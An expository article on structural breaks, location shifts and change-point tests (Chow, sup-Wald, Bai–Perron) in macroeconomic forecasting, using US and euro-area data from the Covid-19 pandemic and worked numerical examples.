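# Structural breaks and change-point detection in macroeconomic forecasting during the Covid-19 restrictions

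## Forecasting models, stationarity and the economic data of the pandemic

Macroeconomic forecasting means predicting the output, employment, prices and spending of a whole economy over time. Central banks, finance ministries and private firms do this with statistical models whose coefficients they estimate from past data, and every such model depends on the assumption that past relationships will continue to hold. A structural break is a lasting change in one or more of a model's parameters. Its date is called the change-point, or break date, and change-point detection refers to the statistical methods for finding it.

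The shutdowns and reopenings of 2020 to 2022 badly strained the assumption of stationarity. Economists had to decide whether the pandemic had permanently changed how economies behave or was an extreme disturbance after which the old relationships resumed. If the change was permanent, a model estimated on data from before 2020 is out of date, but if it was temporary, the model is still good and the data from the pandemic months are the problem. The two look much alike when they begin, and they were even harder to distinguish because some of the jumps in the data came from the way agencies compile their statistics.

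### What a forecasting model does

The simplest useful model predicts a series from its own last value. For the unemployment rate y in month t, a first-order autoregression is

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + ε(t)

Here c is a constant, φ is a slope coefficient (the share of last month's value that carries over), and ε is the shock, the part of this month's value that could not be predicted from last month's. Shocks average zero and have standard deviation σ. To estimate the model, an economist picks the c and φ that minimize the sum of squared shocks in the past data. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the series keeps returning to a long-run mean, μ = c/(1 − φ).

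Suppose c = 0.1 and φ = 0.98, which makes the long-run mean 5 percent. If unemployment is now 7 percent, the forecast for next month is 0.1 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96. Feeding each forecast back into the equation gives the forecast h months ahead:

μ + φ^h · (y(T) − μ)

where T is the forecast origin, the last date whose data go into the forecast. A year out, that comes to about 6.6 percent. So the forecast starts at the latest observation and drifts toward μ at a pace that φ sets. A density forecast, which gives a probability distribution and not a single number, spreads around this path, and its width depends on σ.

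A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them. The number of coefficients grows quickly, and a model of six monthly series with twelve lags needs 438. In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the euro area labour market*, Anderton, Botelho and colleagues (2020) used a VAR of four series, estimated on quarterly data from 1995 to the end of 2019, to interpret the collapse in hours worked in spring 2020. They attributed a little over a third of the fall to labour supply and productivity shocks and about a quarter to weak demand, leaving less than a third in the residual. This split is meaningful only if the coefficients estimated for 1995 to 2019 still held in the second quarter of 2020, which is uncertain.

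A dynamic factor model handles far more series by assuming that a few unobserved common factors drive most of their movement. The model is Y(t) = Λ·F(t) + u(t), where Y is the set of series, F the factors, Λ the "loadings" that link the two, and u the variation specific to each series. In *Recovering from COVID*, Stock and Watson (2025) summarised the pre-pandemic behaviour of 128 monthly and 23 quarterly US series with three factors, then added a fourth for Covid. To forecast a particular series, an economist regresses its future values on today's factors. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) explains that breaks can occur in the loadings or in the coefficients of the forecasting equation, and that the two need not change on the same date.

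### Stationarity, and why differencing is not enough

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations (its correlations with its own past values) do not change over time. Economists who assume stationarity treat their data as "timeless", as INET Oxford, a research institute, put it when introducing a policy paper by David Hendry and Felix Pretis. The autoregression above is stationary in the long run provided that φ lies between −1 and 1 and that c, φ and σ stay constant.

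Textbook remedies mostly address the first condition. If φ equals 1, the series has no mean to return to and every shock has a permanent effect, a pattern known as a stochastic trend. The usual remedy is differencing, which models the change from one period to the next instead of the level. A related remedy, detrending, subtracts a fitted trend line. But Castle, Hendry and Miller, in *Econometric forecasting of climate change*, distinguish stochastic trends from another source of non-stationarity, the location shift, which is a structural break in the long-run mean to which a series returns.

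If an economy's average growth falls from 0.6 percent a quarter to 0.3 percent, differencing the level of GDP produces growth rates that still contain a location shift. A model estimated on the earlier data will keep forecasting 0.6 percent, which is too high on average. Detrending with a single line doesn't help either, because the slope is wrong for both periods. Differencing does help with a one-off step in the level of GDP, which becomes a single spike in the growth rates, but it doesn't remove changes in φ or σ.

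Level shifts can also be mistaken for a stochastic trend. *Market Sensitivities and Growth Differentials Across Australian Housing Markets* (2025) examines a series that follows Australia's mining boom and the decline after it. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test, a standard check for a stochastic trend, could not rule one out. The paper attributes this to the level shifts, because the test often classifies a series as non-stationary even when it returns to a mean within each phase. Adding indicators for boom, decline and recovery made the model's 95 percent prediction band noticeably narrower. The phases were short, so tests within each had little power, and the result is more an illustration than a proof. Still, differencing such a series corrects for a stochastic trend when the problem is shifts in the mean.

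In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) conclude that structural breaks, especially location shifts, cause forecast failure, while a badly specified model rarely does so by itself.

### Four changes that look alike in a plot

It helps to rewrite the autoregression so that each parameter has one job:

y(t) − μ = φ·(y(t−1) − μ) + σ·e(t)

where e is a shock with a standard deviation of one.

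In a location shift, the mean μ changes. If it goes from 5 to 8, the series moves towards 8 and then fluctuates around it. A change in the slope coefficient φ makes disturbances fade faster or more slowly than before. (In a VAR, the slope in question might be the response of unemployment to output.) A change in the error variance, and therefore in σ, makes the swings bigger or smaller but leaves the mean and the persistence the same. Each of these shifts begins a new regime, which is a stretch of time over which the parameters stay constant. An outlier is an extreme observation that does not begin a new regime, because no parameter changes and the series then resumes its earlier behaviour.

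If unemployment jumps from 4 to 15 percent in one month, any of the four could be the cause, and that observation alone cannot show which. The following months provide more evidence. A return to 4 percent suggests an outlier, a long stay near 15 percent suggests a location shift, and wild swings in both directions suggest a larger σ. A gradual decline toward the old mean suggests an extraordinarily large shock whose effect is fading, and the speed of the decline shows whether φ has changed. The causes can still be hard to distinguish, because a run of large shocks in the same direction looks like a shift in the mean, as does a single shock when φ is close to 1 and the effect lasts a long time.

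Statisticians knew this well before 2020. Tsay (1988), in *Outliers, level shifts, and variance changes in time series*, called such events commonplace and complained that analysts often ignored them. Statistical agencies' software has categories for an outlier in a single observation (an additive outlier), a permanent step (a level shift), and a jump that dies away exponentially (a temporary change). Monsell (2021), in *Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS*, used a decay rate of 0.7 a month for a temporary change, which leaves about 12 percent of the jump after six months.

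On 26 March 2020, the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, had to decide how to treat the crisis months in time series with almost no data. Its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) told national agencies to treat these months at least as additive outliers, then to reclassify them as temporary changes or level shifts when more observations arrived. It also warned that using an additive outlier implicitly assumes that the underlying trend is unaffected. The provisional default in official statistics was therefore to assume that the economy would return to its pre-crisis trend.

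### Restrictions, reopenings and the size of the movements

Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020, and Italy ordered its first lockdowns a month later. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and the US administration declared a national emergency on 13 March. In the United States the states set most of the restrictions, so there is no single date of closure or reopening, and anyone who models the restrictions as one dated event has to choose the date. Some states began lifting restrictions in late April 2020, according to Stock and Watson, while Hawaii kept its indoor mask mandate until March 2022. Vaccination began on 14 December 2020, and half the US population had at least one dose by the end of May 2021. The Delta variant followed in June and Omicron in November.

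New weekly claims for unemployment insurance in the US rose from 273,000 in the week ending 14 March 2020 to 2.9 million a week later and 6.1 million in the week ending 4 April. The peak during the financial crisis had been around 650,000. The unemployment rate rose from 3.5 percent in February to nearly 15 percent in April. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending fell by 6.6 percent in March and another 11 percent in April, then grew by 14 percent over the next two months. Together, these changes left spending in June about 5 percent below its February level.

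The composition of spending also changed. Spending on in-person services collapsed, but by June spending on durable goods, which usually falls most in a recession, was 9.4 percent above its February level. Stock and Watson also measured each of their 128 monthly series against its own pre-pandemic volatility. At the worst point of the financial crisis, the series at the fifth percentile was 3.6 standard deviations below its mean, compared with 62.7 in the Covid recession.

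The recovery also departed from earlier patterns. Robert Hall and Marianna Kudlyak had found that unemployment fell at a steady pace in earlier post-war US expansions, by about 0.10 log points (roughly 10 percent of its own level) a year. At that pace, the rate would have fallen from 14.8 percent in April 2020 to about 14.1 percent in October, but it fell to 6.9 percent. The decline then slowed until about April 2021 before speeding up again, and the rate reached 3.9 percent by the end of that year. US GDP also returned to its pre-recession trend, which it had not done after any other recession since 1960, while euro-area GDP did not return to its own trend. The US result is evidence that the disturbance was temporary, at least for the level of US output.

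Galvao (2021), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Macroeconomic Forecasting*, measured the loss of forecast accuracy in Britain using a simple rule, that next quarter's GDP growth will equal this quarter's. For UK growth, measured against the same quarter a year earlier, the rule's root mean squared forecast error (the square root of the average squared miss) rose from 0.29 percentage points in 2019 to 11.36 in 2020. With such a change in variance, a density forecast for 2020 whose width was based on the errors of 2019 would have been far too narrow. Galvao points out that using the errors of 2020 for 2021 might have made the forecast far too wide.

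### A European comparison

Euro-area unemployment rose by only 1.2 percentage points between February and October 2020, to 8.4 percent, although total hours worked in the second quarter were 16.8 percent lower than a year earlier. Governments were paying firms to keep idle workers employed. Anderton and colleagues estimate that in April 2020 such schemes covered 15 percent of employees in Germany, 34 percent in France, 30 percent in Italy and 21 percent in Spain. In 2009 the share did not exceed 3.3 percent in any of the four countries.

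Part of the gap between US and euro area unemployment is a matter of definition. US statisticians count workers on temporary layoff as unemployed. Botelho, Consolo and Dias da Silva (2020) explain in *A preliminary assessment of the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* that euro area workers on short-time work mostly stay on the payroll and so count as employed. Others lost their jobs but could not look for new ones during lockdown, so they were counted as outside the labour force. Gómez and Montero (2020) included both groups and found that 27 percent of people available for work in the euro area were wholly or partly unemployed in the second quarter of 2020.

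Unemployment normally rises by a fairly predictable amount when GDP falls, but in 2020 it did not. In a forecasting model, this resembles a change in a slope coefficient. A structural model of UK unemployment failed in much the same way under the British furlough scheme. Yet Anderton and colleagues found that employment fell about as much as its past relationship with GDP implied, while hours fell by more. It seems more likely that a temporary policy shifted the adjustment from jobs to hours than that the link between output and labour demand broke down.

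### Apparent breaks from measurement

Some oddities in the US data come from survey timing rather than behaviour. The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate covers the week that contains the 12th. In March 2020 that week ended on the 14th, just before jobless claims rose tenfold, so the March rate rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Consumption figures cover the whole month, including the collapse in its second half. In the official data, spending therefore fell a month before employment did. Stock and Watson call that lag an artifact of the survey dates, since weekly payroll and daily spending data show the two falling together. In a monthly VAR estimated on the official series, the lag would nonetheless appear as a real lead of consumption over employment.

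Wage data were similarly misleading. Average hourly earnings rose by $1.34 in April 2020, to $30.01, an increase of almost 5 percent in a month when 20.5 million jobs were lost. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions* (2020), low-paid workers had dropped off the payrolls in disproportionate numbers, which raised the average for those who remained.

Interviewers for the household survey also recorded many laid-off people as employed but absent from work for "other reasons". In a typical April that category holds about 620,000 people; in April 2020 it held 8.1 million. The BLS does not reassign answers after the fact, so it left the official rate alone and published estimates of the error alongside it. Marketplace's *How did everyone get the unemployment rate wrong* (2020) gives them for three months:

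| 2020 | Official unemployment rate | With misclassified workers counted as unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| March | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| April | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| May | 13.3% | 16.3% |

Because of the error, the official series understates the break in April and the rebound in May, as well as the peak. On the corrected figures, the unemployment rate rose by 14.3 percentage points in April, not 10.3, and fell by 3.4 points in May, not 1.4.

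Unemployment claims data also became less reliable. The Labor Department had long used the number of weeks of benefits claimed to estimate the number of people claiming. State offices then fell behind, and applicants filed for several past weeks at once, so a cleared backlog looked just like a new wave of layoffs in a plot. *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, concluded that the number of weeks claimed no longer gave an accurate count of people on benefits.

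### Seasonal adjustment

Seasonal adjustment removes regular seasonal swings from data, such as the layoffs that follow Christmas. Multiplicative adjustment divides the raw figure by a seasonal factor, assuming that seasonal swings grow in proportion to the series. Additive adjustment subtracts a fixed amount. In normal times the choice makes little difference, and agencies usually prefer multiplicative adjustment.

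Seasonal adjustment made a large difference to the count of new unemployment claims in the spring of 2020. The Joint Economic Committee's *Getting an Accurate Picture of New Unemployment Claims* (2020), a brief from a committee of the US Congress, reported 2.61 million actual new claims in early May and 2.98 million after adjustment, which implies that the actual count was divided by a seasonal factor of about 0.88. The same factor would add some 30,000 claims to an ordinary week of 210,000, but in early May it added 370,000 claims that nobody had filed, more than the total for a normal week.

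The BLS switched most of its household-survey series to additive adjustment with the April 2020 figures. According to Monsell, its statisticians also tested each new month as a possible outlier by adding an outlier term and keeping it if its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) exceeded 2 in absolute value. Early in 2021, they raised the threshold to 3.32 because they were worried about flagging too many outliers as the economy reopened. Scoop's *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment* reports that New Zealand's statistics agency also treated affected series in the June 2020 quarter as additive outliers, because its software had otherwise assigned too much of the shock to the seasonal pattern and the trend.

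Weekly unemployment claims switched from multiplicative to additive seasonal adjustment with the release of 3 September 2020, which created a break in the series. Adjusted claims appeared to drop from 1.011 million to 881,000 in a single week, although unadjusted claims rose. When Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* used the same method for both weeks, adjusted claims rose as well.

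A large shock can also distort seasonal adjustment in later years. The software estimates the normal April from recent Aprils, so one very bad April lowers that estimate and makes the following ones look better than they are. In Liberty Street Economics' *Reasonable Seasonals* (2021), David Lucca and Jonathan Wright found that sectors with about 90 percent of US payroll employment had been marked by hand as outliers for April 2020, which removed most of this distortion. They expected the remainder to overstate job growth by roughly 90,000 a month in March and April 2021, an error that would be noticeable in a quiet year but is trivial relative to the swings of 2020. The choice of method may matter even less for series published less often. *COVID19 and Seasonal Adjustment* compares adjustment techniques on Dutch GDP and household consumption, as well as US claims, and finds generally small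 differences.

According to BLS's *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims*, the seasonal adjustment of the claims series is additive for the weeks ending 21 March 2020 to 19 June 2021 and multiplicative before and after. Tests for breaks in the published series therefore span two changes of method, and the first falls in the same week as the economic collapse.

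## How a break distorts forecasts and estimated coefficients

A structural break can make a model forecast badly even if its coefficients were estimated perfectly, because they describe a regime that has ended. Extreme months can also distort the estimates, even if no parameter has changed. Models estimated on data up to 2019 faced only the first problem, but models estimated since then face both unless forecasters exclude the extreme months of 2020 from the sample.

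### A shift in the mean

Take the autoregression with mean μ, slope φ and shock ε, and suppose that the mean moves to μ* while everything else stays the same. From then on the data follow

y(t) = μ* + φ·(y(t−1) − μ*) + ε(t)

A forecaster who doesn't know about the shift still predicts

ŷ(t) = μ + φ·(y(t−1) − μ)

Subtract the forecast from the outcome and the terms in y(t−1) cancel:

y(t) − ŷ(t) = (1 − φ)·(μ* − μ) + ε(t)

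The shock averages zero, but the other term is a nonzero constant, so the average error is the same in every period until the forecaster changes the model. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) derives the same result for a system of several series, in which the speed of adjustment towards equilibrium plays the role of 1 − φ.

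With φ = 0.5 and a mean that drops from 0 to −8, the systematic error is 0.5 × (−8) = −4. Leaving out the random shocks, the series and its one-step forecasts look like this:

| Periods after the shift | Outcome | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| 4 | −7.5 | −3.5 | −4 |
| Many | −8 | −4 | −4 |

The forecasts follow the series down but are always 4 too high. After the series has settled at −8, the model still predicts a rebound to −4, halfway back to the old mean. Hendry and Clements (2001) point out in *Economic Forecasting* that right after an upward shift, such a model instead forecasts a decline.

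The error grows with the forecast horizon. For a forecast h periods ahead it is (1 − φ^h)·(μ* − μ), which here gives −6 at two periods and approaches −8 as h increases. This growth matters most for persistent series. In the earlier unemployment example φ was 0.98, and if the mean rose from 5 to 8 percent, the one-month forecast would be off by only 0.06 percentage points on average, which ordinary monthly noise would hide. The twelve-month forecast would be off by about 0.65 points.

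Re-estimating the model as new data arrive reduces the forecast error only slowly. With 240 months before the shift and 12 after it, the new regime makes up less than 5 percent of the sample, so the sample average moves by less than 0.4 of the full shift of 8. Robust forecasting devices, which are designed to recover quickly after a location shift without modelling it, remove most of the systematic error sooner, but their forecasts are noisier. No rule avoids the initial error if the shift comes after the forecast is made.

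The run of errors after a first miss gives some evidence on whether the change is lasting. Suppose the first error is −4 in each of three cases, again with φ = 0.5 and no other shocks:

| What happened | Successive one-step errors |
|---|---|
| The mean fell by 8 | −4, −4, −4, −4 |
| One shock of −4 hit the series and faded at the usual pace | −4, 0, 0, 0 |
| One observation was off by −4 and the series itself was unaffected | −4, +2, 0, 0 |

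The +2 in the last row arises because the forecaster carries half of the unusual observation forward. Real data are much less tidy because ordinary shocks blur the patterns and a shift may take several periods to complete.

### Nine sources of forecast error

A shifted mean is only one reason a forecast can miss the outcome. Hendry and Clements divide forecast error into nine sources, separating deterministic terms (constants and trends) from stochastic terms (variables that fluctuate, such as last month's value).

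| Source | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in deterministic terms | The long-run mean changes | Errors in one direction |
| Shift in the coefficients of stochastic terms | φ changes, the mean does not | Noisier forecasts |
| Wrong deterministic terms | The model omits a trend or an old location shift | Errors in one direction |
| Wrong stochastic terms | The model omits a lag | Noisier forecasts |
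| Poor estimates for deterministic terms | The estimated mean is too high | Errors in one direction |
| Poor estimates for stochastic terms | The estimated φ is too low | Noisier forecasts |
| Mismeasured data | The latest figure is wrong | Can resemble a location shift |
| Change in the error variance | Shocks become larger | Noisier forecasts |
| Accumulation of errors over the horizon | A year of shocks adds up | Noisier forecasts |

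The 2010 version of Clements and Hendry's breakdown has seven sources of forecast error, but the sources are still divided by whether their average effect is zero. Those with an average effect of zero make forecasts less precise, but not too high or too low on average. Clements and Hendry rank shifts in deterministic terms as the most damaging source, followed by sources that have the same effect, such as an omitted trend or an inaccurate figure at the forecast origin.

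The official US unemployment rate for April 2020 was a bad figure of that sort, 5 percentage points too low because of the misclassified workers. In the example model with φ = 0.98, this error lowers the forecast for May by 4.9 percentage points. The forecast of true unemployment would be far too low even if the coefficients were exactly right.

The breakdown separates the sources of forecast error but doesn't establish which is largest. Hendry and Clements ranked them using theory, simulations and forecasting records from before 2001. They thought changes in the error variance would cause systematic failure only if the shocks were very large. That was a reasonable reading of the post-war record, but the shocks of spring 2020 were very large, so the ranking may not hold for those months.

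### Why a changed slope usually does less harm

Suppose the slope changes from φ to φ* and the mean stays at μ. The one-step error is then

(φ* − φ)·(y(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

The first term averages zero because y is above its mean about as much as it is below. The forecasts are too high in some months and too low in others. Castle and colleagues show that this still holds with many predictors. Even if every coefficient and the mean of every predictor change, the forecast errors become more variable but not systematic, as long as the long-run mean of the series being forecast does not change. If that mean shifts, even a forecaster who has found the exact equations that generated the past data will make systematic errors.

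A location shift can increase forecast errors much more than a change in φ. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the correct model has a root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) of 1. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the forecaster doesn't notice, the RMSFE rises to about 1.12. With φ still at 0.5, a fairly modest location shift of 2 raises it to 1.41, and the shift of 8 raises it to 4.12.

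Slope changes that leave the means unchanged are also hard to detect, according to Hendry and Clements, because they barely affect the forecasts. They can still seriously harm policy advice, because a model that forecasts well can be wrong about a slope that policymakers need to know, such as how much output will fall after a central bank raises interest rates.

If the constant c is fixed and not zero, a change in φ also moves the long-run mean, which is c/(1 − φ). With c = 0.1, raising φ from 0.98 to 0.985 lifts the long-run unemployment rate from 5 percent to 6.7 percent. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call this an induced shift and find that it distorts parameter estimates and leads to forecast failure. The induced shift also required changes to earlier decompositions of forecast errors.

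Another weakness of the averaging argument is that it relies on y being above and below its mean in roughly equal measure. In the spring of 2020, unemployment was nearly 10 points above its mean. Suppose φ temporarily fell from 0.98 to 0.8 in April. Starting from 14.7 percent with a mean of 5, unemployment would then have dropped to about 7.5 percent by October, not far from the actual 6.9. A model that kept φ at 0.98 would have been 1.7 points too high for May and 1.4 too high for June, and it would have kept overpredicting until the gap closed. So a change in slope can produce a long run of errors in one direction, much like a location shift, when the economy starts far enough from normal.

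### How extreme months bend a least-squares estimate

Extreme months also distort a model's estimated coefficients when the estimation data include them. If x is last month's value and y is this month's, both measured from the mean, the least-squares estimate of the slope is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x². This equals the average of the monthly ratios y/x, weighted by x², so a month whose previous value was ten times as far from the mean gets a hundred times the weight.

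Suppose a sample has 240 ordinary months (20 years) in which x has a variance of 1 and the slope is 0.5, and we add a single extreme pair, −60 followed by +20. The −60 is in line with Stock and Watson's figures for the worst-hit US series.

| | Sum of x·y | Sum of x² |
|---|---|---|
| 240 ordinary months | 120 | 240 |
| One extreme pair | −1,200 | 3,600 |
| Total | −1,080 | 3,840 |

The estimated slope is −1,080/3,840, or about −0.28, so its sign has flipped from positive to negative. A model with this slope predicts that a bad month will follow a good one, although good months tend to follow good months in the process that generated the 240 ordinary months. The extreme pair has 94 percent of the total weight, and matching it would take 300 years of ordinary data.

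Checking for large residuals after fitting the line helps less than one might expect. The extreme observation is 50 units from the true line, which has a slope of 0.5, but it pulls the fitted line so close that its residual is only about 3. That is around 2.6 standard deviations of the new residuals, which is unusual but not alarming.

The estimate is distorted when an extreme value is followed by one that does not fit the earlier relationship. If −60 had led to −30, the pair would have lain exactly on the old line, and the extra month would have left the estimate at 0.5 and made it more precise. The effect of the pandemic months on a model therefore depends on whether the economy responded to an enormous shock in the same way as to small ones, which is disputed.

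An unmodelled location shift inside the sample biases the estimated slope upward. Suppose the true slope φ is 0.5 throughout and the shocks have unit variance, but the mean drops by 8 halfway through. A model with a single constant mean gives an estimated slope of about 0.96, because a long stretch above the overall average followed by a long stretch below it looks like extreme persistence. The 2020 data could therefore make a series appear much less persistent than it is if it bounced back, or much more persistent if it didn't.

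### Vector autoregressions with the pandemic months left in

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, estimated a VAR with 13 lags on monthly US data for employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. Only three of those 378 months, March to May 2020, fell during the pandemic.

A VAR of that size has too many coefficients to estimate freely, so they used shrinkage, in which a prior distribution pulls the coefficients towards a simple benchmark. They chose the common Minnesota prior, under which the best forecast of each series is roughly its last value. They estimated the strength of this pull from how well the resulting model fit the data.

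When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months like any others, the estimated shrinkage became much weaker, because only a large change in the coefficients could fit such extreme observations and stronger shrinkage would have prevented that change. The estimated responses of the other series to a surprise rise in unemployment were explosive, growing over time instead of fading, and were so unreasonable that the paper does not plot them. Forecasts that assumed a given path of unemployment were also unreasonable.

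Lenza and Primiceri don't say which feature of the data caused the explosion. One plausible cause is the small rise in unemployment in March followed by an enormous one in April. To fit this sequence as normal behaviour, a model needs coefficients that turn small increases into huge ones. The estimates returned close to their earlier values when Lenza and Primiceri allowed for a temporary jump in the volatility of the shocks, and also when they ended the sample in February 2020. This strongly suggests that the three months caused the explosion.

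The distortion was smaller in other VARs. *Pandemic Priors* (Cascaldi-Garcia, 2022) used eight monthly US series from January 1975 to March 2022 and compared a standard estimate with one that adjusted separately for each month from March to August 2020, about 1 percent of the sample. The coefficients for share prices and consumer prices hardly changed. Without the adjustment, the coefficient of consumption on its own previous value was so much lower that the two ranges of estimates barely overlapped. Employment and unemployment also appeared less persistent, while industrial production appeared more persistent.

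A handful of observations from the worst of the disruption was enough to reverse the short-run labour market forecast made nearly two years later, in March 2022. The unadjusted model predicted that employment would rise for a couple of months and then level off, while unemployment would begin to climb almost at once. The adjusted model predicted that employment would grow for about ten months and unemployment would fall for about eight.

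Nobody knows the true coefficients of the US economy, so comparing two conflicting sets of estimates can't show which is right. In a 2023 revision of the paper, Cascaldi-Garcia therefore simulated data with known coefficients. The simulation had four series of 600 periods, and shocks of 5 to 20 standard deviations hit all four in period 501. The larger and more persistent the shock, the further the standard estimate was from the true value. For the hardest-hit series, the true value lay outside the whole range of estimates. Because the simulation kept the underlying coefficients constant, it shows that extreme shocks can create the appearance of a break, but not that they did so in 2020.

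The pandemic months can also distort shrinkage in the opposite direction. *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19* (Hartwig, 2022) examines the Minnesota prior, which economists routinely scale by each series' estimated volatility. The higher the volatility, the more tightly the prior holds the coefficients on that series near zero. If the pandemic data make a series look five times as volatile, the prior variance of those coefficients falls by a factor of 25. When Hartwig updated the prior mechanically with quarterly US data, it became very tight for output and other real variables and removed many of the links between series. Forecasts of real variables improved at first, but a large VAR then missed the build-up of inflation in 2021.

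The two findings are compatible because Lenza and Primiceri re-estimated the overall strength of the prior, which loosened to fit the new data, whereas Hartwig updated the volatility figures that go into it. An economist who only reruns last year's code on the latest data can run into either problem.

### Accuracy can change when the coefficients do not

Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecast accuracy. A sudden run of bad forecasts therefore does not by itself show that the coefficients have broken.

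Suppose a series follows y(t) = β·x(t−1) + ε(t), where x and ε both average zero and are independent of each other. A forecaster who believes that y is unpredictable always forecasts zero. The expected squared error is

β²·(variance of x) + (variance of ε)

If β and both variances equal 1, the expected squared error is 2. If the variance of x then rises to 9 while β stays the same, the expected squared error rises to 10. Forecasts can therefore become much worse without a coefficient break.

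A relationship can also appear without changing a forecaster's expected accuracy. If β rises from 0 to 1 while the shock variance falls from 2 to 1, and the variance of x stays at 1, a forecaster who still assumes β = 0 has an expected squared error of 2 both before and after the break.

That second case needs a convenient coincidence, since the two changes have to cancel. The first needs only a change in volatility, which 2020 supplied in abundance. The jump in forecast errors that Galvao measured for UK growth could therefore have happened with every coefficient intact. (A change in the variance of ε would itself count as a structural break under the broad definition; Rossi's argument is about coefficients such as β.)

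Rossi advises forecasters to test accuracy directly and over short periods, because a long average can hide large errors. Forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. Over the full period the errors roughly cancelled, and a standard test found no sign of bias, with p-values of about 0.8. A test over shorter rolling windows rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

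This is good advice for someone who only needs to know whether a model still forecasts well. Determining whether the pandemic changed how the economy behaves requires testing the coefficients and means directly.

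## Finding and dating breaks in a completed sample

To test for a break, economists compare how well a model fits when its coefficients are fixed throughout the sample with how well it fits when they can change at some date. Extra coefficients always improve the fit, if only by chance, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would normally produce. The standard tests are meant for data with steady volatility and for breaks well away from either end of the sample, and data that end in 2021 or 2022 meet neither condition.

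### From one suspected date to every date

The Chow test applies when an economist has a particular date in mind. It involves estimating the model three times: on the whole sample, on the part before the date and on the part after it. Let S, S1 and S2 be the three sums of squared residuals (the gaps between actual and fitted values), T the number of observations and k the number of coefficients. The test statistic is

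F = [(S − S1 − S2)/k] / [(S1 + S2)/(T − 2k)]

The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator is roughly the average squared residual after the split. With 120 months, two coefficients, S = 100 and S1 + S2 = 90, F is about 6.4. If the coefficients had never changed, F would average about 1 and exceed 3.07 only 5 percent of the time, so a value of 6.4 would be good evidence of a break.

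A significant Chow test at March 2020 would not show that the coefficients changed that month, even though the date seems ideal for the test because nobody needed a statistical search to find it. Boldea and Hall warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that the result may reflect a change at some other date. In a sample from 1990 to 2025, a break in 2008 would also make the coefficients before and after March 2020 differ. And an economist who picks the date after looking at a plot has already done an informal search, which the critical value of 3.07 does not account for.

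The sup-Wald test searches for a break by computing a Wald statistic at every date in a permitted range and keeping the largest. The Wald statistic is closely related to the F statistic and can allow for autocorrelated errors or errors with uneven variance. For one coefficient and a date fixed in advance, the 5 percent critical value is 3.84. For the largest statistic, it is 8.58 when the search covers the middle 70 percent of the sample and 9.10 when it covers the middle 80 percent, according to the tables that Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund (2021) use for their software in *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data*.

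The critical values are larger because the maximum of many noisy numbers tends to be high even when nothing has changed. If 20 independent tests each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64 percent. The problem is less severe here because moving the date by a month hardly alters the two subsamples, so statistics at neighbouring dates are far from independent. Comparing the maximum with 3.84 would still produce far too many false breaks.

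### Several breaks: the Bai–Perron procedure

In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published what became the most widely used method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. The economist first sets a minimum regime length, usually 15 percent of the sample, and a maximum number of breaks, usually five. The computer then runs a separate regression on every stretch of data that is long enough and stores its sum of squared residuals. For a given number of breaks, the estimated dates are those that minimize the total across all regimes.

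Checking every combination of dates would take too long. With 396 months of data (33 years) and no minimum length, there are about 78 billion ways to place five breaks. But there are only 78,606 different stretches of data, and the same stretches keep recurring in different combinations. Dynamic programming avoids the repetition with the rule

best(m, t) = minimum over s of [best(m − 1, s) + SSR(s + 1, t)]

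Here best(m, t) is the smallest possible total for the first t months with m breaks, and SSR(s + 1, t) is the stored sum for months s + 1 to t. If the last break comes after month s, the earlier breaks must be the best ones for the first s months, which the computer has already found. Once the regressions are done, the computer only has to add and compare sums.

Adding a break never worsens the best fit, so the economist needs a rule for when to stop. Kim, Qu and Perron (2026) recommend in *sysbreak* beginning with a "double-maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to the maximum. If this test rejects stability, the economist tests one break against two, then two against three, continuing until a test fails to reject. To test ℓ breaks against ℓ + 1, the economist keeps the ℓ estimated dates, runs a one-break test inside each of the ℓ + 1 segments and takes the largest statistic.

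The double-maximum test matters when a change later reverses. Suppose the mean of a series is 0 for 30 months, 3 for the next 30 and then 0 for another 30. Ignoring random shocks, a model with a constant mean has a sum of squared residuals of 180. The best single break reduces this to 135, because one segment still mixes high and low months, while two breaks reduce it to zero. An economist who began by testing one break against none might stop there and conclude that the mean had not changed.

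Ditzen and colleagues illustrate the sequence with the relationship between US Covid deaths and the previous week's cases, using 82 weeks of national data from January 2020 to August 2021. They started from no breaks against one:

| Breaks assumed | Statistic for one more | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107.50 | 8.58 |
| 1 | 31.25 | 10.13 |
| 2 | 6.96 | 11.14 |

The third test does not reject, so the procedure stops at two breaks, which it dates to mid-May 2020 and mid-March 2021. Estimated deaths per 1,000 reported cases fell from 59 to 14 and then to 6. The critical values rise down the table because each test takes the maximum over more segments.

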